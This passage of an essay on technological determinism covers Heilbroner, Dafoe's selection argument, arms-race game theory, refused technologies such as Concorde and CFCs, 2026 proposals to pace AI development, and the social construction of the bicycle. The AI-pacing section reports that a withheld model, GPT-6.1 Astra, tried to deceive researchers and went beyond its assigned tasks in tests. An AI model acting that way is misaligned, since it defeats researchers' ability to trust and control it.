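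The timing of contracts is easier to study. If military need alone determined when the Pentagon ordered a new weapon, the date should have little to do with when a particular factory was running out of work. Melman reported that for more than a decade the major firms tended to receive a new contract just as an old one was ending, and he argued that this could not have happened by chance. This pattern is good evidence that the Pentagon fitted its orders to the factories it already had. It doesn't show whether officials did so to protect their own power or whether anyone in their jobs would have wanted to keep the factories open.

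## Technological determinism and competitive pressure

Winner replied to the Marxists that leaders of any class would have to take much the same steps to maintain the technology. Critics call such claims technological determinism, usually as a dismissal. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* lists Ellul and Winner among the writers who presuppose a determinist view, and notes that critics have called this view empirically inadequate. But the term covers several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

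### Three senses and four uses

The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three senses of "technological determinism", which Brian Martin describes in a review of the essay collection that included Bimber's chapter. In the nomological sense, technology causes social practices according to laws of history, so the state of a society's technology determines what the society becomes. In the normative sense, standards such as efficiency and productivity become independent of political and ethical values. In the unintended-consequences sense, nobody can foresee what a technology will do, so people end up with a future they did not plan.

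Bimber argued that only the nomological sense is both technological and deterministic. One of the other senses rests on standards of efficiency, which are beliefs that people could give up. Another rests on unforeseeable effects, which wars and tax laws also have and which are, if anything, a reason to doubt that history has a fixed course. Bimber also restricted "technology" to artefacts, because a definition that includes methods of production already counts part of society as a cause. Martin remarks that hardly any historian is a determinist by this standard. According to The Frailest Thing's review, *Does Technology Drive History?*, Bimber used Marx as a test case and concluded that any theory meeting the standard would be implausible.

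Ellul fits the normative sense best, since he thought technique was replacing other values with efficiency. He also made law-like claims, such as automatism, but Bimber would not count these claims as technological because Ellul's "technique" includes propaganda and office procedure.

Winner's technological drift is about unintended consequences, and his reverse adaptation is about norms. His technological imperative comes closest to a law, but it applies only to people who want to keep the technology. Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, quotes Winner's definition of determinism from *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) as the view that innovation is the basic cause of social change and people can only "sit back and watch". Winner thought this understated the choices people really have. He preferred the term "technological somnambulism", by which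 he meant that people sleepwalk into new ways of living because they accept devices without asking what else will change. That describes the first snowmobile buyers well, but not the later ones, who could see what they would lose by refusing.

In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt distinguishes four uses of determinism. As a description, it is a claim about how technology and society change. As a method, it is advice to start from a society's technologies and work outwards, which a historian can follow without believing that technologies explain everything. As a justification, it is used to defend decisions, as when an employer tells staff that new machinery leaves no alternative to dismissals. As a norm, it resembles Bimber's normative sense, in which decisions about large technologies escape political accountability and are made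 on grounds of efficiency.

Wyatt's distinction helps explain why determinism has outlived its refutations. Historians may refute it as a description, but it will work as well as before as an employer's excuse to staff who have never read them. Wyatt later endorsed Dumit and Sanabria's remark that arguing for a better definition of technology does not change the continuing effect of the standard view. Winner complained more harshly in 2001 that scholars of technology were so inward-looking that they did not notice how far their theories were from the general belief that people must scramble to catch up. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes this complaint in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026).

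### Heilbroner's limited determinism

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended determinism as a description, with many reservations. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He asked whether technologies follow a fixed order, and whether each imposes a particular kind of society.

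Heilbroner gave three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. Like Ellul, he pointed to simultaneous inventions. He also argued that technology rarely advances in sudden leaps. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. Finally, many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. Heilbroner explained the fixed order by the limits of what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was only a toy. A useful steam engine required a metalworking industry and the capital to support it, which took a long time to accumulate.

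Heilbroner's claims about society were more modest. A steam-mill needs workers who come to one place at fixed hours and managers to supervise them. It does not need capitalists, since the Soviet Union ran similar factories without them. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He called for a "soft determinism", and expected the computer to produce a society with technicians and bureaucrats whether capitalists or commissars were in charge.

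Heilbroner applied even this limited claim only to certain periods, and Winner borrowed that restriction when he described drift. Many societies have taken little interest in improving their methods of production. Under capitalism, competition pushes producers to improve them. A mill owner who ignores a cheaper method loses customers to one who uses it, so the method spreads without anybody deciding that society should have it. To the people affected, technical change then seems to arrive, in Heilbroner's words, "in a manner as indifferent as it is imperious".

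Martin writes that Heilbroner later retreated towards soft determinism, in which technology and society influence each other. The retreat was small, since Heilbroner had already used the phrase in 1967. The most useful part of his argument is the mechanism, because it makes determinism depend on whether producers are competing, which people can check.

### The order of inventions

Critics deny that inventions come in a fixed order. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) argue in *Introductory essay* that apparently identical inventions often turn out to differ in important ways. They are answering the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who also relied on simultaneous inventions and asked in 1922 whether the steamboat was not inevitable once people had the boat and the steam engine.

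Similar inventions are also poor evidence of a fixed path if their makers copied each other or a common source. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union, though hostile to each other, developed similar ballistic missiles partly because engineers in both countries modelled them on the German V-2. The Americans had V-2s and most of the team that designed them, while the Soviets built replicas with help from some of the designers.

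The critics are right to reject a strict sequence. Heilbroner's constraints rule out some inventions at a given time, but they don't determine which of the possible ones comes next. People had to master electricity before they could build a nuclear power station, but they could have mastered it and never built one. Heilbroner also cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explode. Heilbroner takes this as evidence that inventions arrive in clusters, which suggests that flight was likely once people had the necessary knowledge and materials, though with 21 ways to fly, the form it took was much less certain.

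A weaker claim, that inventions have a window in which they are likely to appear, remains plausible. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a supporting example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with the method, so it was unlikely to stay unused for long. However, such windows are easier to see afterwards.

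### One technology, different societies

The historian Lynn White attributed feudalism to the stirrup, which held riders firmly enough to fight at full charge. This kind of fighting needed armour, warhorses and long training, so, he argued, society reorganised to support an elite of landed warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman grant that something like this may have happened among the Franks, but point out that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Feudalism also depended on other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

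There are many similar cases. Understanding Society mentions a comparison of the different ways the United States, Britain and France used the railway. Richard Bulliet, another contributor to the collection Martin reviewed, found that social barriers kept block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport out of mainstream use in Islamic countries. The same effect can appear without the supposed cause. Gilfillan noted that Japan had women office workers with practically no help from typewriters, which engineers had credited with bringing women into offices.

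These cases refute any law by which one technology always produces one kind of society, but they do not show that some social cause determines everything instead. Peter Perdue compared farming in China, medieval Western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia, and found that technology, population and class structure each failed as a single explanation. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that determinism is partly true as a theory of society, because technology affects how people live together. They object more strongly to the idea that technology changes independently and then affects society from outside.

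In 1066 William of Normandy invaded England with mounted knights, won at Hastings and gave much of the country to his followers. The battle was close, and the English army had fought another invader less than three weeks earlier, so the result does not prove White right about the stirrup. But the conquest brought England the kind of society he described, which it had not had before. The English could organise themselves differently only until a neighbour with an army of knights conquered them.

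### Dafoe's selection argument

White himself wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door. In his 2015 article, he proposed this competition as the mechanism that determinists had been missing.

Dafoe was trying to explain why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study particular decisions closely tend to conclude that ideas and interests shaped the technology. Those who study change over centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as faster transport and greater use of energy, and tend towards determinism. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right at the scale they study. He compares the second group to an observer who notices that the tide is highest when the moon is overhead. Scientists who study only wind and thrown stones would be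 wrong to dismiss this pattern, but the observer still has to explain it.

Dafoe's explanation is a process of selection:

1. Groups differ in the technologies they use and the ways they live, partly by choice.
2. Some technologies help a group to produce more or to fight better.
3. Groups that adopt these technologies gain resources and can expand.
4. Other groups then copy them, lose ground or disappear.
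5. Over time, most surviving societies use the advantageous technologies, whether or not people wanted that result.

He calls this military–economic adaptationism. It is a special case of a broader theory in which other pressures, including culture and the natural environment, also select among ways of living. Constructivist explanations, which emphasise ideas and local decisions, are another special case.

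A trend can be constrained even when everyone chooses freely. Suppose the rulers of a tenth of a region's land adopt cannon, and the rest refuse on principle. In each generation, the refusers lose a fifth of their remaining land to the adopters. After ten generations, the refusers' share of the region has fallen from 90 per cent to about 10 per cent (0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.097). Rulers who use cannon now hold the rest, although no ruler has changed his mind about them.

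In practice, rulers usually notice which rivals are winning and copy them before losing everything. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a history of aircraft design. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so they can find its flaws without crashing an aeroplane. Similarly, a general staff that foresees a defeat can reform its army before the war.

The argument applies only under certain conditions. The technology must give an advantage in production or war, so the theory explains little about the design of a bicycle. Rivals must be able to reach the group that refuses the technology, with no authority or agreement strong enough to restrain them. The period must also be long, since wars are rare from day to day but common over centuries. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times, which should leave societies more room to choose, but he thinks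 the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, brought gunmakers together under central control and paid them not to make firearms. Japanese gunsmiths still made some matchlocks, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says that the country lost the technology, but the weapons changed little in two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He promised to return with more ships, and did so the next year. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

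Japan fits the scope conditions well. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner. Once steamships reduced the protection of the sea, Japan's rulers had little choice but to adopt modern weapons. They still had other choices, and the reformers' decision to rule in the emperor's name was one of them.

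Dafoe admits that few cases are so clear. He also cites Britain's local electricity systems, which he thinks suited its political traditions and lasted until they became too expensive. In the interview he dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament created the body that built the national grid, more than forty years after the first of the laws that kept supply local. Selection was slow enough to leave people with a costly arrangement for decades.

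Like Hughes's technological momentum, the theory becomes circular if the only evidence of a technology's advantage is that it spread. The case of Perry's ships avoids this problem because anyone on the shore could see what the ships could do. Vicarious selection is harder to check, since a scholar can always suppose that leaders who faced no visible threat had imagined one. Dafoe concedes that critics could equally attribute such behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. Comparing countries exposed to competition with sheltered ones would help test these explanations. If competition matters most, exposed countries should adopt new weapons sooner than sheltered countries whose leaders hold similar beliefs.

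### Two rivals

Competition can also lead people to a result they all dislike. Suppose two states, North and South, must each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state.

| | South restrains | South adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | 3 each | North 1, South 4 |
| **North adopts** | North 4, South 1 | 2 each |

If South restrains, North gets 4 by adopting and 3 by restraining. If South adopts, North gets 2 by adopting and 1 by restraining. Whatever South does, North does better by adopting, and the same is true for South. Both therefore adopt and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

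Now suppose that inspectors always detect adoption and that any state that adopts incurs a penalty of 2. Adopting alone brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. Adopting alongside the rival brings 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from restraining alone. Whatever its rival does, each state now does better by not adopting, so neither adopts and neither incurs the penalty.

The penalty works because adopting yields only 1 more than restraining in either case, so any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. If inspectors detect adoption with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds 1 as long as they catch more than half of violations. With a penalty of 10, they would need to catch more than one in ten.

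Two rivals can sometimes both hold back without an outside penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose each state holds back until the other adopts the weapon, then adopts it in every later round. A state that adopts first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in each later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always *d*, it can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds, so it loses more than it gains on average when *d* is above a half. The threat of retaliation fails if the weapon is powerful enough to end the rivalry, because there are then no later rounds.

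The claim that "no one can stop" may therefore hold for each rival alone but not for the two together. If both have adopted and North stops alone, North falls from 2 to 1 while South rises from 2 to 4. If both stop, each gains 1. A government that points to its rival's weapons has shown only that stopping alone would leave it worse off. To prove that the two states cannot stop together, it would have to show that they can't verify restraint or can't penalize violations enough to deter them.

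The numbers also don't measure how much a unit is worth. Losing one might mean a bad year for a company, but for Japan in 1853 it might have meant losing independence. Companies' problem is also usually easier because one government can inspect and fine all of them. States have to set up inspections and penalties themselves, and with twenty states instead of two, a single one that refuses inspection may be enough to undo the arrangement.

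### When belief in inevitability fulfils itself

Critics also argue that talk of inevitability hides interests and discourages action. MacKenzie and Wajcman think that people who believe technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it. Dotson (2015) extends this criticism to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that developers should be able to try new technologies without prior approval.

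Zachary sees the same habit of mind in an October 2025 lecture on artificial intelligence by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders took for granted that AI would transform the country, and proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and public health insurance for everyone. The belief had not made him passive, but his proposals would help people live with the effects of AI without changing how companies develop it, which is roughly what MacKenzie and Wajcman would expect.

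An employer who blames dismissals on new machinery may be telling the truth, even though it benefits from being believed. One way to test the claim is to ask what would happen if the employer kept the staff, and whether the answer would change if its competitors had to follow the same rule. If the firm would lose little by keeping them, the claim is an excuse. If it would go bankrupt acting alone but survive under a common rule, the firm has no good choice by itself, but the industry could solve the problem by adopting the rule.

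Critics object that technological determinism discourages people from trying to shape history. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape it need a realistic idea of what is possible. Otherwise they will spend their effort where competitive pressure cancels it out. This is sensible advice if the pressure is real and not merely assumed.

In the two-rival example, each state's beliefs about the other make no difference, because adopting is better whatever the other does. But if adopting alone brought only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and gives little advantage, North would prefer to restrain if South restrains (3 against 2.5) and to adopt if South adopts (2 against 1). If North thinks South will adopt with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and adoption 2.5 − 0.5*p*, so North adopts when *p* is more than one third. Both states therefore restrain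 if each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will adopt, but if each puts the chance at 40 per cent, both adopt and each takes the other's weapon as proof that it was right.

A similar effect may partly explain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip. Dafoe cites it as a trend that does not look like the sum of what people were trying to do. But chip makers and their suppliers also planned around the expected doubling, and a company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had good reason to do the same.

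The atomic bomb is a more serious example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs. It also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. The warning led eventually to the Manhattan Project, set up to build a bomb before Germany did. Zachary points out that the Americans were racing a rival that never made a sustained effort. They could not have known this in 1939, and their fear was reasonable. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. By then the American government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, so learning that Germany had no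 bomb was no longer enough to stop the project.

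## Technologies that were refused, slowed or abandoned

The abandoned American supersonic airliner counts against the claim that whatever can be done will be done. Winner quotes a speaker who had no doubt that ever faster supersonic airliners would be built. In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop one that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. In 1964 it also flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react to sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed at the end said they could not learn to live with them. Both houses of Congress voted to end the funding in March 1971, after opponents objected to the noise, the cost and possible damage to the ozone layer. Two years later regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

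Britain and France carried on with Concorde. Their 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause, and when a British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it decided it could not safely do so. Concorde carried passengers from January 1976 to October 2003, but only the two countries' own airlines flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired, though some people still want to. Boom, an American start-up, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

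Congress refused to fund a supersonic airliner, Europe built one anyway, and the airlines later gave it up. Airliners have not become faster in half a century, which is enough to refute the speaker's certainty that they would. The case is weaker evidence that people can turn down something they badly want, because Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that hardly any airline wanted one. It would not have troubled Winner, who invites readers to send him lists of changes that people truly chose and promises to agree with them.

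### Guns in Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a weapon comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese sailors brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the end of the century armies were using thousands of them. Perrin argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword, partly because the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He dated the shogun's control of gunmaking to 1607, when officials began to vet orders and approved few except the government's own.

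Historians of Japan have corrected much of this. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that farmers kept large numbers of guns throughout the period, mainly to drive boar and deer off their crops, and that the authorities licensed these guns. The country also had no major war to fight after 1638, which explains the lack of battlefield guns without assuming a special attachment to swords.

The shoguns had a selfish reason to control gunmaking, since rival lords with guns could have overthrown them. The policy ended after Perry's arrival, so it counts as a delay, but it lasted so long that most people who lived under it would have had no reason to think it temporary.

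### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They soon tightened the agreement to end production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

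The Montreal Protocol made it harder for countries to leave the sacrifice to others. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not refuse to join and take over the market. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported that one of the banned gases was being released again. Other researchers traced much of the new emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell back within about a year.

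Manufacturers could keep making refrigerators because other chemicals could replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed limits for years but began to support them in 1986, and critics suspected that it expected to profit from the substitutes. The world has almost completely abandoned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

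### Nuclear power

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never switched it on. In a referendum in November 1978, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Some opponents were probably voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had tied his reputation to the plant. The result is still hard to reconcile with Hughes's idea of momentum, since a finished power station with trained staff and a large debt is about as strong an example of momentum as one could find.

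The French government, by contrast, ordered reactors so quickly after the oil price rose in 1973 that they came to supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. France and Austria could buy much the same equipment, and they diverged mostly because of politics.

Decisions to abandon a technology are often revised later. Sweden's parliament resolved in 1980 to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but six are still running and the government wants more. Germany decided on a phase-out in 2000, postponed it in 2010, brought it forward after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

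Austria has kept its ban on nuclear power, but its utilities built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, near the unused Zwentendorf reactor, and the country imports electricity from neighbours that have nuclear plants. The ban removed the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf, which some voters had feared, but did very little to reduce nuclear power in Europe, as others had hoped. The Dürnrohr station also added coal smoke for some decades.

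### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Winner found little evidence that scientists had ever suppressed their own work because it might harm people. He knew of one recent exception, the halt that molecular biologists called in 1974 to some experiments with DNA, and remarked that it was predictably short-lived. But the biologists had only meant to pause the research until they could agree on safety rules, and they resumed it in 1975 once they had done so.

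After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human beings, and nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned child. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology is probably not the only obstacle. But the temptation to clone people is fairly weak, because Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts and infertile couples already have safer ways to have children.

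Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, so it might remove a disease from a family for good. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He and a few colleagues had been able to break a restraint that nearly everyone else in the field observed.

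His experiment did not start a race, though. A fertility clinic that refuses to edit embryos can stay in business even if another clinic edits them, whereas a lord without guns might well lose to a lord who has them. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so the refusal to edit them may also turn out to be a delay.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

A handful of famous examples could mislead. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is an attempt to collect cases more systematically. The group looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly fall on them, perhaps because they had ethical objections or worried about people far away. These cases belong to the group's wider collection, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which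 requires only that somebody seems to have had a large incentive and did not act on it.

The narrower definition excludes many cases, including the shoguns, who were protecting themselves. Congress fits only in part, because it was also saving money. A scientist who could become famous by editing embryos, but refuses because they think it wrong to experiment on children, fits well.

One case AI Impacts has investigated is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that benefit would go to the world at large rather than to whoever paid for it, so it is not clear that any government has given up that much itself. But opposition has slowed the research. Harvard scientists abandoned a small outdoor experiment in 2024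 after years of objections.

AI Impacts searches for cases of restraint, so its collection cannot show how common restraint is. If people had resisted 20 dangerous technologies, the list would look the same whether they had been tempted by 25 or by 1,000. The collection can still refute the claim that nobody ever resists. Learning what makes restraint work also requires studying attempts that failed.

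### When restraint works

In most of these cases only a few people had to agree. Congress could end Boeing's project with a vote, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Outsiders could usually tell whether the parties had complied, since an airline, for example, cannot operate in secret. Often the harm was easy to see or hear. But Austria had suffered no nuclear accident when it voted, and a large number of fertility clinics have refrained from cloning, so neither visible harm nor a small number of actors seems essential.

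In every case, there was also a tolerable substitute, and rivalry was fairly weak. Passengers could take a slower aeroplane. Austria lost some money by leaving its reactor idle, but France did not become a threat to Austria by building more reactors.

Restraint failed with the hydrogen bomb, where rivalry was strong. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build it. President Truman ordered the work in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and the dates suggest that fear of the Soviet Union decided the matter. Winner quotes Oppenheimer's explanation for later dropping his opposition, which was that by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and concludes that nobody can reasonably be expected to resist such a temptation. But Truman gave his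 order more than a year before anyone had that design.

Yet the United States and the Soviet Union did sometimes hold back. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and a convention banning biological weapons. Missile defence needed huge radars that satellites could photograph. In 1983 the Americans spotted a Soviet radar in a place the treaty did not allow, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to dismantle it. The biological convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme until about the time the country collapsed.

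The comparison is imperfect, because missile defences worked badly in 1972 and neither side gave up much. But it supports the lesson of the two-rival example, that enemies can restrain themselves if each can catch the other cheating. If they can't detect cheating, restraint probably has to wait for the rivalry to weaken.

### Pacing AI in 2026

Winner wrote in 1977 that any proposal to limit technical innovation broke a fundamental taboo. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made such a proposal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm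 could keep up. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Sixteen days later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model it had launched in early September.

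OpenAI therefore refused one model and delayed the technology by a month or two. This is good evidence that a company in a close race can hold back a model it has already built. It is less clear that OpenAI acted out of concern for other people, since a model that deceives its users is also a poor product. A model withheld from the public also still exists. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe the most powerful internal models their companies have built can no longer be released safely.

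On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would regulate AI companies' internal work as well as their releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model (one of the most capable) or to use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and the law would moderate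 the pace of the whole industry.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and has moved the training of its next model from November to January. The shorter wait is what one would expect if waiting hurts a company only when it waits alone. Amodei says that a single company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories could bear its fixed costs, but that these would not work for the many small custom models that other businesses use. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $50 million. How strong this objection is depends on which models the law covers. Rules for frontier models alone would spare most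 small firms, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the speed. Whether a waiting period would favour Anthropic depends on how the rule is written. Making every company wait 90 days after each new generation of models would preserve a three-month lead, while making only the company with the most capable model wait would give its rivals those 90 days to catch up.

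Eleven weeks after the September essay, Congress had passed no new law, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything they passed.

Some of the conditions for restraint are present. Few companies can train the most capable models, and evaluators working inside them could check what they do. But rivalry is strong among the companies and between the United States and China. Amodei wants the two governments to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips out of China. The chip controls might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they also give China reason to doubt that it is being offered a fair bargain. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays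 of weeks, and both still intend to build the next model.

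## The social construction of technology

People influence a technology more often by changing its design than by refusing to pay for it, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner. The social construction of technology, or SCOT, is a research programme that explains the form and success of artefacts by how groups interpret and contest them. Pinch and Bijker set it out in 1984, using the bicycle as their main technological example.

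### How the method works

Pinch and Bijker borrowed their most important rule from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Around 1900, physicists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and some believed in N-rays, which do not. A sociologist who explains the first belief by the evidence and the second by wishful thinking relies on knowledge the physicists did not yet have.

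Under this rule, historians of machines can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, or its failure by saying that it didn't. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, treats working as part of what needs explaining, since efficiency is relative to other factors. The rule is a sensible precaution against using later outcomes to explain earlier choices. Physical facts still matter, because a boiler that bursts can't supply steam to any group that wants it.

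*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* sets out the method in three steps. The researcher first describes the artefact as the relevant social groups see it. A relevant social group is made up of people who attach the same meaning to the artefact, whether or not they make or use it, so the researcher looks for people who talk about it in the same way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the groups included manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who objected to cycling altogether.

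An artefact that means different things to different groups has interpretive flexibility. Pinch and Bijker apply this term to the artefact's design as well as to opinions about it. Groups that see different problems want different solutions, so several rival machines appear.

The researcher then traces how this variety shrinks. Closure occurs when the groups regard the problems as solved, and stabilisation is the gradual process by which people come to see one version as simply "the bicycle". Closure can be rhetorical, as when advertisers persuade buyers that a machine is now safe. It can also occur when people redefine the problem and accept a device for one purpose after rejecting it for another. Finally, the researcher explains why the groups thought as they did, which Bijker does by examining the goals, theories and habits their members share.

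### The bicycle

The pedals on early pedal bicycles, known as bone-shakers, turned the front wheel directly. One turn moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, which Scientific American (1973) puts at perhaps 10 feet. Without gears, the only way to go further on each turn was to use a bigger wheel, so makers eventually built front wheels 60 inches across. A wheel that size moved the rider about 15.7 feet per turn (π × 60 inches), close to the 16 feet a modern bicycle covers with a chain and two sprockets.

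The rider of a high-wheeler sat almost above the front axle, and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Young men liked it partly because the danger let them show off their nerve and skill. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes how the same bicycle was a "macho machine" to them and a danger to women and older men. Riders who wanted speed asked for an even larger front wheel, while people who were afraid of falling wanted a lower seat, a smaller front wheel or a tricycle. Manufacturers tried all of these. From the late 1870s some used a chain to drive the rear wheel, which let a small wheel carry the rider as far per turn of the pedals as a large one, and by 1885 the Rover "safety" bicycle had roughly the modern shape.

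In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinary surgeon in Belfast, patented an air-filled tyre. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, recounts that Dunlop thought it the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and impractical, and sporting cyclists did not mind being shaken. Then riders with air tyres began to win races. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy used them to win every English championship for safety bicycles. The organisers still held separate championships for high-wheelers, but hardly anyone entered in 1892, and they dropped them the next year. On Pinch and Bijker's account, closure came because racing had redefined the tyre, and cyclists who had no use for a cure for vibration accepted it as a way to go faster.

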